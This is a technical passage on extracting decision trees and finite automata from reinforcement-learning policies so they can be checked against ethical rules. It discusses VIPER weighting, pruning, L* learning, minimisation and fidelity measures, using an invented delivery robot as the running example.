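The weights can also make trees much smaller. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes to reach the full score of 21, while DAgger without weights needed 7,967. For a score of 20, the figures were 127 and 3,459. Bastani and colleagues suggest that this is because VIPER prioritises accuracy in critical states. Smaller trees are faster to analyse. Computing how much an input can change before the action does took under 3 seconds per state for the smaller tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the larger one.

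The weights made little difference in a later experiment. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) present INTERPRETER, a method that can collect its data with or without the weights. On the original Atari version of Pong, trees with the same number of nodes performed about equally well either way. They offer three possible explanations: the network's Q-values may have been inaccurate, their trees used more flexible tests, and they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. The weights may therefore matter less than the first result suggests, in which case one could change or drop them with little loss in performance.

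### What the weights miss

Because the weight measures lost reward, a state in which an action breaks an ethical rule but loses no reward has almost no weight. Bastani and colleagues do not discuss this consequence. It is an inference from the formula, illustrated with invented numbers, and not a published experimental result.

Suppose the delivery robot's network was rewarded only for speed but learned to wait at occupied crossings, because pushing past pedestrians takes about as long as waiting for them. The worst action there loses only 0.1 points, compared with an average of 10 in other states. Suppose also that 500 trips contain 100,000 states, of which about 1,000 are occupied crossings. After VIPER draws a new training set of the same size, only about 10 examples are occupied crossings.

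Separating 10 examples from 100,000 barely improves the Gini index, so a tree with a limited number of leaves probably won't include a test that separates them. The resulting tree could go at every crossing. On ordinary trips, it would agree with the network in about 99% of states and earn almost the same reward, so the final selection step could still select it. But it would enter an occupied crossing on 88% of trips, while the network does so on 0.2%.

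In this case, the check fails, and someone can compare the violation with what the network does. The opposite error, in which the tree passes but the network breaks the rule, is more dangerous. Suppose the network waits for most pedestrians but goes when the person is carrying an umbrella, as one in ten does. The network violates the rule on about 18% of trips. The new training set contains about one example with an umbrella, so even a tree that has a branch for occupied crossings will probably wait for everyone. That tree passes the check, with violations on 0.2% of trips.

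This problem is less serious if the reward includes a large penalty for entering an occupied crossing, because the same formula then gives those states a high weight and VIPER concentrates on them. Safety experiments often penalize failure in a similar way, for example by ending the reward when a pole falls, so their results may not carry over to a rule that the reward leaves out.

A high-scoring tree can still be unsafe even when the reward fully covers the rule. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, tested three VIPER trees on the cart-pole task, where every step earns a reward until the system becomes unsafe. All three scored near the maximum, but none passed verification for 200 steps. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly miss the failure.

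A missing reward can also affect the network itself. According to its manual, players of the Atari game *Seaquest* should rescue divers, but the game gives points for killing enemies and not for each diver collected. Kohler and colleagues found that neither the network nor its tree brought the divers to the surface. Adding one line to the tree's program, without changing the network, raised the tree's share of cases with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%.

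### Giving rule-relevant states enough weight

The remedy is to choose the weights with the rule in mind. One option is to reserve a fixed share of each training set for states relevant to the rule. At 20%, a set of 100,000 states would contain 20,000 occupied crossings, about 2,000 of them with umbrellas, but these would be copies of only 1,000 different states, about 100 of them with umbrellas. It is better to start extra simulated trips at occupied crossings, with many kinds of pedestrians, and use the network to label the new states.

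Another option is to add a constant to the weight of every rule-relevant state. Li and colleagues use a related method. It penalises a tree for the reward that its chosen action would lose, and one version adds a fixed penalty for any disagreement with the network. They introduced the fixed penalty to make small trees imitate the network more closely, not for ethical reasons, but it also penalises disagreements where no reward is at stake. If the penalty is the same in every state, occupied crossings still have little influence on the tree because they make up only 1% of states, so the penalty would need to be larger there.

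Experiments by König and colleagues indirectly support oversampling. They started half of the training runs in regions from which a verifier had found failures. On the cart-pole task, the average number of steps verified as safe rose from 63.8 to at least 85.1 after two rounds of training. Without these starting states, reaching that level took ten rounds. The support is indirect because their trees learned directly from reward rather than by copying a network. A surrogate's labels must still come from the network, even where the network does the wrong thing.

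Oversampling requires a way to compute `occupied` for every training state, and the extra examples can outnumber ordinary ones in the same leaf, making the tree wait in states where the network goes. VIPER's selection step also needs to change. It should keep a tree only if the tree agrees with the network often enough on a separate set of occupied crossings, however much reward it earns.

### Depth and features

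A deeper tree can make finer distinctions but is harder to read and check. In *MoËT*, Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) increased the maximum depth of VIPER trees until performance stopped improving, at depth 8 for the cart-pole task, 20 for a simulated lunar lander and 30 for Pong.

On harder tasks, the trees often score lower than the networks they were distilled from. *DiPRL* (2026), a paper on learning policies as programs, reports that VIPER trees matched the network on the cart-pole task. But they scored 0.55 against the network's 0.97 on the DoorKey puzzle, and 164 against 283 on the lunar lander task.

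A tree can also score higher than its network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) reports one tree for the lunar lander that averaged 233 points, while its network averaged 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. The higher score is an advantage if the tree replaces the network, but it also shows that the two behave differently in some situations, so a tree used as a surrogate for verification could pass a check that the network would fail.

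The choice of features matters as much as the depth. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the tree seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, instead of pixels. INTERPRETER uses the coordinates of objects on the screen and removes those that never change, which reduced the features from 172 to 54 in *Seaquest*. Kohler and colleagues note that if the features omit the player's oxygen level, the tree cannot learn to act on it. Similarly, if the robot's features include the distance to a crossing but not the pedestrian score, oversampling cannot produce a tree that waits only when somebody is there.

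Correlated features can also make a tree's tests misleading. In Pong, the opponent's vertical position is 99.9% correlated with the ball's, and one of the six tests in a small INTERPRETER program used the opponent's position instead of the ball's. Researchers can spot such a shortcut in a tree and replace it by hand. But when two features are nearly interchangeable in the data, CART may choose either, so the test in the tree does not prove that the network relies on the same feature. A tree for the robot might test whether the traffic light is red when the network actually responds to the pedestrian, and the tree and the network would then behave differently at a crossing with a broken light.

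### Slanted tests and mixtures of trees

An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a cut-off, so all its boundaries run parallel to the axes. This is awkward when a decision depends on how two features relate. If the robot should brake whenever the remaining distance is less than its stopping distance, an ordinary tree has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase of tests, whereas an oblique tree can compare the two distances directly.

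INTERPRETER adds the difference between each pair of features to the data and then runs CART. Trees with 64 nodes matched or surpassed the networks on six of eight Atari games. Without the differences, even large trees did not come close to matching the networks. The number of possible tests grows with the square of the number of features, so on some games the computer ran out of memory until Kohler and colleagues removed the constant features. Oblique trees still failed on two simulated walking robots.

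Vasic and colleagues instead use MoËT, a mixture of several small trees with a gating function that scores each tree using a linear function of the current state. In the version intended for verification, the tree with the highest score chooses the action. The boundaries between the regions where different trees choose can have any slope. In a grid maze where the right action depends on which side of the diagonal the agent is on, a VIPER tree needed 9 nodes for a five-by-five grid and 21 for a ten-by-ten grid, while MoËT needed 3 for both.

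On the cart-pole task, the best mixtures agreed with the network over 99% of the time, compared with 97% for VIPER. One of them amounted to a single rule that pushes right if a weighted sum of the four features exceeds −1 and left otherwise. Mixtures still translate into logical constraints, but verification slows as trees are added. It took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight.

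When several agents interact, extracting each tree separately can fail because the states that one agent reaches depend on what the others do. *MAVIPER* grows the agents' trees together, predicting the other agents' behaviour from their trees, and gives more weight to states critical to the interaction. These weights again measure reward, so if two delivery robots meet at a crossing, the method may capture how they avoid delaying each other but miss how they treat the pedestrian between them.

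### Pruning

Pruning makes a finished tree smaller. The safest kind merges two leaves that share a parent and choose the same action, which does not change the policy. Other kinds cut the tree at a fixed depth or replace a branch with a leaf if nearly all the examples in that branch have the same action.

Ringer and Tokic developed a pruning method that also accounts for how often the policy uses each node. It runs the tree, counts the visits to each node, and removes a batch of the least-visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree and keeps the change if the reward has not fallen too far. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries again. In most of their tasks, this worked better than pruning by depth or by the mix of actions. A lunar-lander tree shrank from 1,024 leaves to 32 while its average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4, although the rewards varied widely between runs.

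Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that some rarely visited nodes are crucial for the reward, so they test the reward after each cut. This test doesn't protect an ethical rule that the reward leaves out. The robot's branch for occupied crossings handles only about 1% of decisions, and a branch for umbrellas handles about 0.1%. If removing these branches doesn't lower the reward, they will be among the first cut. A pruning method for surrogates should therefore also reject any cut that changes the tree's action on a separate set of rule-relevant states.

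### Whether people can understand the trees

People often describe decision trees as interpretable, but there is no agreed way to measure this. Kohler and colleagues (2025) object to treating fast verification as evidence of interpretability, an inference they attribute to Bastani and colleagues. Trees and networks are verified with different programs, so a difference in speed may reflect the software. More fundamentally, a solver can search thousands of branches in seconds, but a person trying to follow them would soon lose track. Even the 769-node Pong tree, which is small for a solver, is large for a human reader.

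Counting nodes is also an imperfect measure, because computing one action requires only a single path through the tree. Kohler and colleagues therefore distinguish between working out the action in a given state and reading the whole policy. They estimate the difficulty of working out an action by the time a computer needs to choose it, and the difficulty of reading the policy by the program's size in bytes. To make the comparison fair, they rewrite every policy as plain Python code with all its calculations spelled out.

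Trees were more interpretable than neural networks when measured by computing time, but small networks could beat trees with a similar number of parameters when measured by program size. The best compromise between reward and interpretability was a small network for the lunar lander and a tree for Pong. Small networks with worse interpretability scores took longer to verify. Kohler and colleagues did not time the verification of trees in this experiment, so it does not show that fast verification makes a tree easier to understand than a network.

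These measures are also only substitutes for human understanding. Kohler and colleagues argue that their results fit earlier user studies, but they did not test any readers. For their 2024 paper, though, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated policies for Pong, and INTERPRETER received the highest ratings for explainability, interpretability and trust. However, the participants were specialists, the game was simple, and a high rating does not show that somebody could predict what a policy will do. Ringer and Tokic measure interpretability by the number of leaves, but concede that a larger tree may be easier to read if its features are clearer.

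A reader checking an ethical rule may not need to understand the whole tree. For the crossing rule, a program can extract just the branches that can apply when the crossing is occupied. A pedestrian-safety expert could then read those branches and ask, for example, why the robot waits at a pedestrian score of 0.5 and not at 0.3. This works only if the features mean something to the expert.

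## Extracting a finite automaton from a policy with memory

A decision tree has no memory, so it is a poor copy of a network that has one. When a parked van blocks the robot's view of a crossing, a network with memory can make the robot wait if it has just seen a pedestrian walk behind the van, and go if it has seen nobody. A tree, however deep, has to output the same action in both cases, so its action will differ from the network's in one of them.

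*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) gives a small example in which an agent can move up or down and three of its five states look identical. The agent must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. If it has no memory and always moves up, it reaches the goal with probability 1/3. With two memory states, it can alternate between up and down, which meets the requirement.

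Many ethical rules depend on the past. For example, they may allow the robot to photograph a recipient only if the recipient agreed earlier, to reverse only after sounding a warning, and to leave only if it has not promised to wait. Designers can add a feature such as "consent given" to a tree's input, but this feature describes what the robot should remember, which may differ from what the network has stored. A recurrent network keeps its memory in a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and nothing in the vector indicates which numbers record consent, if any do. A tree could take the whole vector as input, but the checker would then need a model of how the vector changes at each step, and that model is the network itself. An automaton avoids this by replacing the vector with a finite set of memory states and the network's updates with a table of transitions between those states.

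### Rounding the hidden state

Koul and colleagues obtained their small automaton for Pong by rounding the network's memory. They recorded the hidden states from many runs and used them to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Each unit in the middle layer rounds its value to −1, 0 or +1, so B units can produce at most 3^B different codes. They inserted this autoencoder, called a quantized bottleneck, into the original network so that all memory passed through the code before reaching the next step. They used a second bottleneck to encode the features that the network computes from the screen. When the insertion changed the network's behaviour, they trained the modified network further to reproduce the original's action probabilities.

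They then ran the modified network and recorded the old memory code, the observation code, the new memory code and the action at each step. Each distinct memory code became a state of the automaton. The recorded transitions filled a table with one row per memory state and one column per observation. A standard minimisation algorithm then merged states that it could treat as equivalent.

The limit of 3^B is usually far above the number of states that occur. For Pong, 64 units allow about 3.4 × 10³⁰ codes, but in one version the runs produced only 373, which minimisation reduced to three. The number of units still matters. One test was to recognise strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes only four states. With 16 units, the method found a four-state automaton that classified every test string correctly. With 8 units, it produced 115 states and classified only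 96% correctly. A large automaton can therefore result from too narrow a bottleneck rather than from complicated behaviour in the network.

Because the table comes from recorded runs, it is blank wherever a combination of memory state and observation never occurred. The Pong table has 373 × 372 = 138,756 cells, and most stay empty because the game plays out much the same way each time. If none of the delivery robot's recorded trips included a recipient who agreed to a photo and then changed their mind, the cell for "consent given, recipient withdraws" would be blank, and anything the checker assumed about it would not come from the network. As with occupied crossings, the remedy is to simulate such cases deliberately and record what the network does.

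Rare situations can cause errors even when they do occur in the runs. In the game *Breakout*, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The original network scored 773, but the modified versions scored only 377 to 423 because they did not press the button and ran out of time. Koul and colleagues traced such losses to poor reconstruction in rare parts of the game. This happened even though they had added random moves to make the training runs more varied.

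### Finite-state controllers for uncertain environments

Carr and colleagues extended the method to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which several states may give the agent the same observation. For each memory state and observation, one part of their finite-state controller gives the probability of each action, and the other gives the next memory state after the agent acts. The controller and the POMDP together induce a Markov chain in which each state pairs an environment state with a memory state. The model checker PRISM then tests the property on this chain. If the check fails, the procedure either gives the controller more memory or retrains the network, depending on how random the controller's choices are in critical states.

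They tested the method on 13 grid problems of three kinds. In Maze and Grid, the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. In Navigation, the aim is to maximise the probability of reaching a target without hitting an obstacle. They compared the method with two solvers that work directly from the model, PRISM-POMDP and SolvePOMDP, and with an earlier extraction method with hand-designed memory. The computer had a memory limit of 12 GB.

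| Problem | Environment states | Extracted controller (memory states) | Hand-designed memory | PRISM-POMDP | SolvePOMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(1), cost | 11 | 4.33 (2) | 4.31 | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| Maze(2), cost | 14 | 5.34 (3) | 5.31 | 5.23 | 5.23 |
| Maze(5), cost | 23 | 13.29 (3) | 14.40 | 13.00 | 12.04 |
| Maze(10), cost | 38 | 23.02 (5) | 100.21 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Grid(3), cost | 9 | 2.90 (3) | 2.90 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
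| Grid(4), cost | 16 | 4.20 (7) | 4.32 | 4.13 | 4.13 |
| Grid(5), cost | 25 | 5.91 (9) | 6.62 | out of memory | 5.42 |
| Grid(10), cost | 100 | 12.92 (9) | 13.63 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Grid(25), cost | 625 | 35.32 (16) | 531.05 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Navigation(4), probability | 256 | 0.92 (8) | 0.92 | 0.93 | not applicable |
| Navigation(5), probability | 625 | 0.95 (8) | 0.92 | out of memory | not applicable |
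| Navigation(10), probability | 10,000 | 0.90 (8) | 0.85 | out of memory | not applicable |
| Navigation(20), probability | 160,000 | 0.98 (9) | 0.96 | out of memory | not applicable |

PRISM-POMDP ran out of memory on seven of the 13 problems, and SolvePOMDP on three of the nine it could attempt. Extraction produced a controller for all 13, although it was slow on small problems. It took 80 seconds on Maze(1), which SolvePOMDP solved in 0.3 seconds, and more than two hours on the largest problem. Carr and colleagues describe their results as within 2% of the optimum, but the extracted controllers for Maze(5) and Grid(5) were 10% and 9% worse than SolvePOMDP's solutions. On most of the larger problems, neither solver finished, so there is no optimum to compare with.

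These results show that the controllers perform well at navigation. They do not include fidelity, which is how often the controller chooses the same action as the network. Carr and colleagues had no need to measure fidelity, because they retrained the network ten times along the way and intended the controller to replace it.

### Learning an automaton from queries

Another approach treats the system as a black box and learns an automaton from its answers. The classic algorithm, L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, uses two kinds of query. A membership query takes a word (a sequence of symbols) and returns whether it belongs to the language (the set of accepted words). An equivalence query takes an automaton and returns whether it classifies every possible word correctly. If it doesn't, the query also returns a word that the automaton gets wrong. The literature calls this word a counterexample,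 but "distinguishing word" is clearer here because the word reveals a mistake in the automaton rather than a violation of a rule.

The rule "no act before consent" is small enough to work through by hand. It involves two events, `c` (the recipient consents) and `a` (the robot acts, for instance by taking a photo). The word `ca` obeys the rule and `ac` breaks it. L\* keeps a table whose rows are words and whose columns are possible continuations. The lecture notes *DFA learning* call these access words and test words. Each cell records whether the row followed by the column obeys the rule, and words with identical rows count as the same state.

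At first, the only column is the empty continuation. The empty word and `c` obey the rule, while `a`, `aa` and `ac` break it. There are two different rows, so the first automaton has two states. It stays in its accepting state after `c` and moves permanently to a rejecting state after `a`. It therefore prohibits acting altogether, because it is in the same state after consent as at the start.

The equivalence query therefore fails, and the distinguishing word could be `ca`, which the rule allows but the automaton rejects. L\* adds the continuation `a` as a second column:

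| Events so far | Nothing follows | `a` follows |
|---|---|---|
| none | obeys | breaks |
| `c` | obeys | obeys |
| `a` | breaks | breaks |

The rows for "none" and `c` now differ, which gives three states: no consent yet, consent given, and rule broken. Further membership queries show that `ca` and `cc` have the same row as `c`, so the automaton stays in "consent given" after either event. The words `aa` and `ac` have the same row as `a`, so it also stays in "rule broken". The second equivalence query succeeds. In total, the extraction uses membership queries for 11 different words and two equivalence queries. A tree over the current event could not express this rule, because the event `a` is harmless after consent and a violation before it.

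A language is regular if some finite automaton recognises it exactly. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) explains that L\* finds the unique smallest automaton for any regular language in a polynomial number of steps. For a policy, each query has to return the action that the network takes after a sequence of observations, instead of yes or no. Koul and colleagues note that existing query methods would need this extension to Moore machines. The early experiments with L\* and neural networks used sequence classifiers, not policies.

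### Approximating the equivalence query

To answer a membership query, we feed the word to the network and read the output. An equivalence query is much harder because there are infinitely many words to compare. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) think an exact answer is probably intractable, so in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* they approximate it with a second automaton.

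They build this second automaton by dividing the space of hidden states into regions, starting with a single region, and treating each region as one state. A program then runs the same words through both automata. When the automata classify a word differently, at least one is wrong, and the network's own output shows which. If the L\* automaton is wrong, the word becomes the answer to the equivalence query. If the second automaton is wrong, the program splits one of its regions. The search ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

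Every distinguishing word found this way is real, because the method checks it against the network. Agreement between the two automata is weaker evidence, because both can make the same mistake. The method recovered exactly the intended language in 36 of 54 trials with networks trained on random regular languages. In one trial, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly, although the intended language needed five states.

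The method was still much better than random testing. On a network trained to recognise balanced parentheses, it found ten distinguishing words within 400 seconds, while random sampling found two. The resulting automaton agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training words, compared with 87.12% for the automaton from random sampling. Another network, trained to recognise email addresses, had made no errors on 40,000 training words or 2,000 test words. The method quickly found that this network accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such errors in the same time. Similarly, a network that has never taken a photo without consent in thousands of test runs could still do so after an unusual sequence of events.

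Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, use random words but choose their number to give a statistical guarantee. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the sample size for the i-th equivalence query as

(1/ε)(i ln 2 − ln δ)

Here ε is the acceptable rate of disagreement and δ is the acceptable risk that the true rate is higher. If both are 0.01, the third query needs 669 words. If the network and the automaton agree on all of them, the automaton passes. The guarantee covers only words drawn from the same distribution, which limits its use for rare events.

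Mayr and colleagues also tested a rule with the same pattern as the consent rule. In a model of a car's cruise control, the driver may brake only after accelerating, with no other braking in between. They trained a network to recognise valid sequences, and it was right on 99.91% of test sequences. They then extracted automata from the network and checked them against the rule. With ε and δ at 0.01, four of five extractions finished within 200 seconds, and three of the four automata violated the rule. But all the counterexamples were spurious, because the network rejected every violating sequence that the checker returned. A search through 2 million sequences for each failing automaton also found no real violation. A direct search for sequences that the network accepts and the rule forbids took less than a second and found none. Khmelnitsky and colleagues also use the rule to guide the search.

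### Controllers with random choices

Many neural policies output a probability for each action, and an automaton that always takes the most likely action can omit the policy's violations. Suppose the robot's network takes a photo without consent with probability 0.02 at each delivery. A deterministic copy would never take that photo, so it would pass a check that the network fails.

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) extract controllers that can choose both their actions and their next memory state at random. The method uses only recordings of observations and actions, so it does not depend on the network's design. One version uses an older algorithm called Alergia, which first arranges the recordings in a tree, where runs that begin in the same way share a path until they diverge. Alergia then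 merges nodes whose recorded futures do not differ significantly, which Hudák and colleagues check with a chi-squared test. The frequencies in the merged nodes provide the controller's probabilities.

If the policy is equivalent to some finite controller, Alergia finds it given unlimited data. With limited data, it can merge nodes that should remain separate. If only five recordings include a withdrawal of consent, the test may detect no difference between "consent given" and "consent withdrawn", and the resulting controller would treat them alike.

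The other version trains a new network, the "self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network" (SIG), to predict the recorded actions. SIG's memory is limited to a choice among a number of memory states that the user sets in advance. Training needs small changes to have gradual effects, so during training SIG uses a blend of states, which increasingly concentrates on one state. Afterwards, a program runs SIG on every combination of memory state and observation and copies the resulting probabilities into a table. The table has no blanks, but its entries for combinations missing from the recordings are extrapolations. Hudák and colleagues designed SIG partly because the number of possible codes in a quantized bottleneck grows exponentially with the number of units.

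They compared both versions with SAYNT, a leading POMDP solver, on seven problems with 4,800 to 520,000 states. SIG used three memory states on each problem, while Alergia's controllers averaged between 4 and 20. On *evade*, which has 314,000 states, the network and the Alergia controller both reached the goal with probability 0.85, compared with 0.84 for SIG's controller and 0.58 for SAYNT's policy. SAYNT did better on *rocks*, a smaller problem, scoring −36.91 against −48.70 for SIG and −51.49 for Alergia. Like the scores of distilled trees, these figures measure performance, not fidelity to the network.

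A few memory states were not always enough. In harder tests, a single policy had to work in many variants of an environment. On an obstacle-avoidance problem, the performance gap between the network and its extracted controller widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues let SIG keep its memory as continuous numbers, it performed as well as the network, so they concluded that the limited memory caused the gap rather than the training.

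### When no small automaton exists

Finite automata cannot represent every behaviour. To recognise balanced parentheses of any depth, a system has to count how many are still open, and a finite automaton can only count up to a fixed limit. In the experiment by Weiss and colleagues, L\* first produced an automaton correct to depth 1, then one correct to depth 2, and so on. L\* may never stop on a language that is not regular, so Mayr and Yovine limit the number of states.

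Promises can create the same problem. If the robot owes a second visit for every missed delivery, it has to count the visits it still owes. If that number has no upper limit, no finite automaton can keep the count exactly. If the robot can never owe more than ten, 11 states are enough for the count. Most machines have such practical limits, but someone has to know the limit and check that the automaton can count that high.

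Even when a finite automaton exists, it can be too large to use. Omlin and Giles proposed dividing the range of each number in the hidden state into equal intervals. With 50 numbers and two intervals each, this gives 2⁵⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁵. When Weiss and colleagues tried the method on networks for ten-state languages, it often produced more than 60,000 states in 1,000 seconds and still covered almost none of the long test sequences.

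Their method also produced large automata when a network had learned something more complicated than its designers intended. One network was supposed to recognise simple lists in a data format, but the extracted automaton had 441 states when time ran out. The method adds a state only when the network's outputs require it, so this complexity came from the network. A large automaton also makes the later check harder, because the number of combined states is the number of environment states multiplied by the number of memory states. The largest navigation problem of Carr and colleagues has up to 1.4 million combined states with nine memory states, and would have up to about 70 million with 441.

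*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem in Atari games with added randomness. Different episodes shared few memory states, so the automata consisted mostly of separate paths. The rounding may have been inadequate, or the network may store many separate patterns of action and match each new situation to the nearest one. In the second case, better extraction would not produce a small automaton.

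### What minimisation can hide

Minimisation makes an automaton smaller by merging states that lead to the same actions. If the table has no blanks, the merged automaton takes exactly the same actions as before, so a check of those actions gives the same result. If the table has blanks, the algorithm can fill them with values that allow more merging, and the automaton may then behave differently in situations the recordings did not include.

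Danesh and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On seven deterministic Atari games, minimisation left the scores unchanged. On a simulated lunar lander with random starting conditions, it lowered two automata's scores, from 180.4 to 165 and from 204.9 to 147. They do not discuss why, but unrecorded combinations are a likely cause. It is therefore safer to check the automaton before minimisation, or to mark the blanks as unknown and have the checker consider every possible action there.

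Danesh and colleagues were more concerned that a reader can no longer interpret the merged states. In the minimal automata for Pong and Bowling, very different moments of the game led to the same state. For Pong, Koul and colleagues had concluded from the minimal automaton that the policy reacts only to the current observation and needs no memory. Danesh and colleagues started from the large automaton and simplified only its display, for example by drawing a long sequence without branches as a single arrow. In one Pong automaton, the observation made a difference at only one point, where a tiny shift in the ball's starting position selected one of three loops of moves. Removing two of the loops did not lower the score, and the remaining automaton played a fixed sequence without using the screen.

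Merging can also remove a distinction that an ethical rule needs. Suppose the robot behaves identically when it has not yet asked for consent and when the recipient has just refused. Minimisation merges the two states. A rule against asking again after a refusal then can't be checked from the merged state alone, because that state doesn't show whether the recipient has refused. One solution is to label the state after a refusal "refused" and merge only states with the same label. Another is to record refusals in the environment model.

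Like pruning a tree by its reward, the pruning that simplified the Pong automaton can remove a branch that matters only for checking an ethical rule. Danesh and colleagues used it to find which observations mattered for the game, not to preserve the policy's exact behaviour, so the model checker should be run on the unpruned automaton.

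## Measuring how closely the surrogate matches the network

Before anyone checks a rule on a finished tree or automaton, they need to know how well it copies the network. The usual measure is fidelity, or action agreement, which is the share of states on which the surrogate and the network choose the same action. For a network π, a surrogate π̂ and a set X of states,

fidelity = |{s in X : π̂(s) = π(s)}| / |X|

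Recent work such as *ReShap* (2026) still uses fidelity. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), a study of drone teams, computes it on 20,000 held-out state-action pairs. On a test set of that size, even a fidelity of 98% would leave 400 disagreements, and the percentage wouldn't show where they occur.

### The crossing robot at 99.5%

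Suppose the delivery robot makes 50 trips, which gives 10,000 recorded decisions. Of these, 100 are made at crossings where a pedestrian is present. The network waits if the pedestrian comes from the right but drives on in the half of cases where the pedestrian comes from the left. The tree waits for every pedestrian. In all other states, both drive on.

The tree and the network disagree on 50 of 10,000 decisions, so their overall agreement is 99.5%. All 50 disagreements fall in the 100 rule-relevant states, where agreement is only 50%. The tree would pass the check even though the network enters an occupied crossing on about 64% of trips.

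A second tree that never waits for anyone also disagrees with the network on 50 decisions:

| Agreement with the network | Tree that always waits for people | Tree that never waits |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 decisions | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Average of the figures for "go" and "wait" | 99.7% | 50% |
| 100 occupied crossings | 50% | 50% |
| 50 with a pedestrian from the left | 0% | 100% |
| 50 with a pedestrian from the right | 100% | 0% |

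The second row is balanced accuracy, the average of the agreement in states where the network goes and the agreement in states where it waits. It exposes trees that only repeat the most common action, which can otherwise score highly. In *ReShap*'s recordings from two Atari games, for example, one kind of network took the same action throughout, so a surrogate that always took this action would have scored 100%. But balanced accuracy makes the first tree look even better, because its 50 errors are all among the 9,950 states where the network goes.

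Fidelity should therefore be reported separately for each rule, using only the states relevant to that rule. A single figure for all the ethical rules would have the same defect as the overall figure. If the robot makes many more decisions about photos than about pedestrians, good agreement on photos would hide the 50% agreement at crossings.

The direction of the disagreements matters too. Both trees score 50% at occupied crossings, but the first misses 50 violations by the network, while the second shows 50 that the network does not commit. The two kinds of disagreement are easy to count separately.

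Rule-relevant states are also few, so the agreement rate measured on them is less certain. If the tree and the network had agreed at all 100 occupied crossings, the true rate of disagreement there could still be almost 3%, at the 95% confidence level. With 10,000 decisions and no disagreements, the upper limit would be 0.03%. Both limits assume that decisions are independent, but decisions from the same trip often aren't. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026), which copies a language-model agent into a smaller model, computes its confidence intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related decisions, such as trips, instead of single decisions.

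### Whose states

Most studies measure fidelity on states from the network's own runs. This shows how well the surrogate predicts the network in ordinary use, but not what happens once the surrogate is in control. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) copied networks into ordered lists of if-then rules. On the cart-pole task, a list of nine rules agreed with the network on about 90% of held-out states, but it scored about 210 against the network's 490 and almost never balanced the pole to the end. On the lunar lander, lists trained only on the network's runs agreed with it more often as the tests in their rules became finer, yet they kept crashing.

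Agreement on states from the surrogate's runs shows whether the network would make the same decisions along the checked paths, because the model checker explores the states that the surrogate reaches. This measure misses states that only the network reaches. If the network takes a short cut through a school car park and the tree never does, the tree's runs contain no decisions from the car park.

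If the network and its surrogate are both deterministic and choose the same action in every state the network can reach, they have the same possible runs, because they start in the same state and each action leads to the same possible next states. The choice of test states matters when agreement is imperfect or the test covers only a sample.

A third option is to choose difficult states. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, recorded a network that reroutes electricity in a simulated grid, and kept only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its permitted load. Their tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. Including quiet periods might have raised this figure, but would have made it less informative about emergencies.

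In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning with Soft Decision Trees*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) compared their trees' actions with the network's on an evenly spaced grid of states. For the mountain car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the grid had 100 positions and 100 speeds. A grid covers rare situations, but it gives every state equal weight and can include states that never occur. In their cart-pole experiment, each run started within 0.05 units of the centre, while the grid extended to 2.4 units on either side. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may be why agreement on the grid did not clearly track performance for some of their trees.

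There is no general threshold for how closely a surrogate must agree with the network. On the mountain car, about 80% agreement on the grid was enough to match the network's return, but Garrido-Merchán's rule list failed despite 90% agreement on the network's own cart-pole states.

Fidelity can also change with the environment. Garrido-Merchán trained networks to fetch a key and open a door on an eight-by-eight grid, then moved their surrogates to other grids. Trees that tested absolute coordinates earned no reward on a six-by-six or sixteen-by-sixteen grid, where the networks still did well. Trees that tested relations, such as whether the agent faced the key, kept working. A rule list that tested similar relations also kept working, although it had agreed with the network on only 90.7% of states on the original grid, compared with about 98.7% for the relational trees. Likewise, fidelity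 measured in one district is weak evidence of how closely the delivery robot's tree will match its network in a district with wider roads.

### Networks that choose at random

A network that samples its actions at random can choose a different action when given the same information again. *Staged Semantic Distillation* corrects for this by rerunning the network on the recorded information and counting how often it repeats its recorded decision. The paper then divides the surrogate's balanced accuracy by the network's. The ratio is 1 if the surrogate predicts the recorded decisions as well as the network does.

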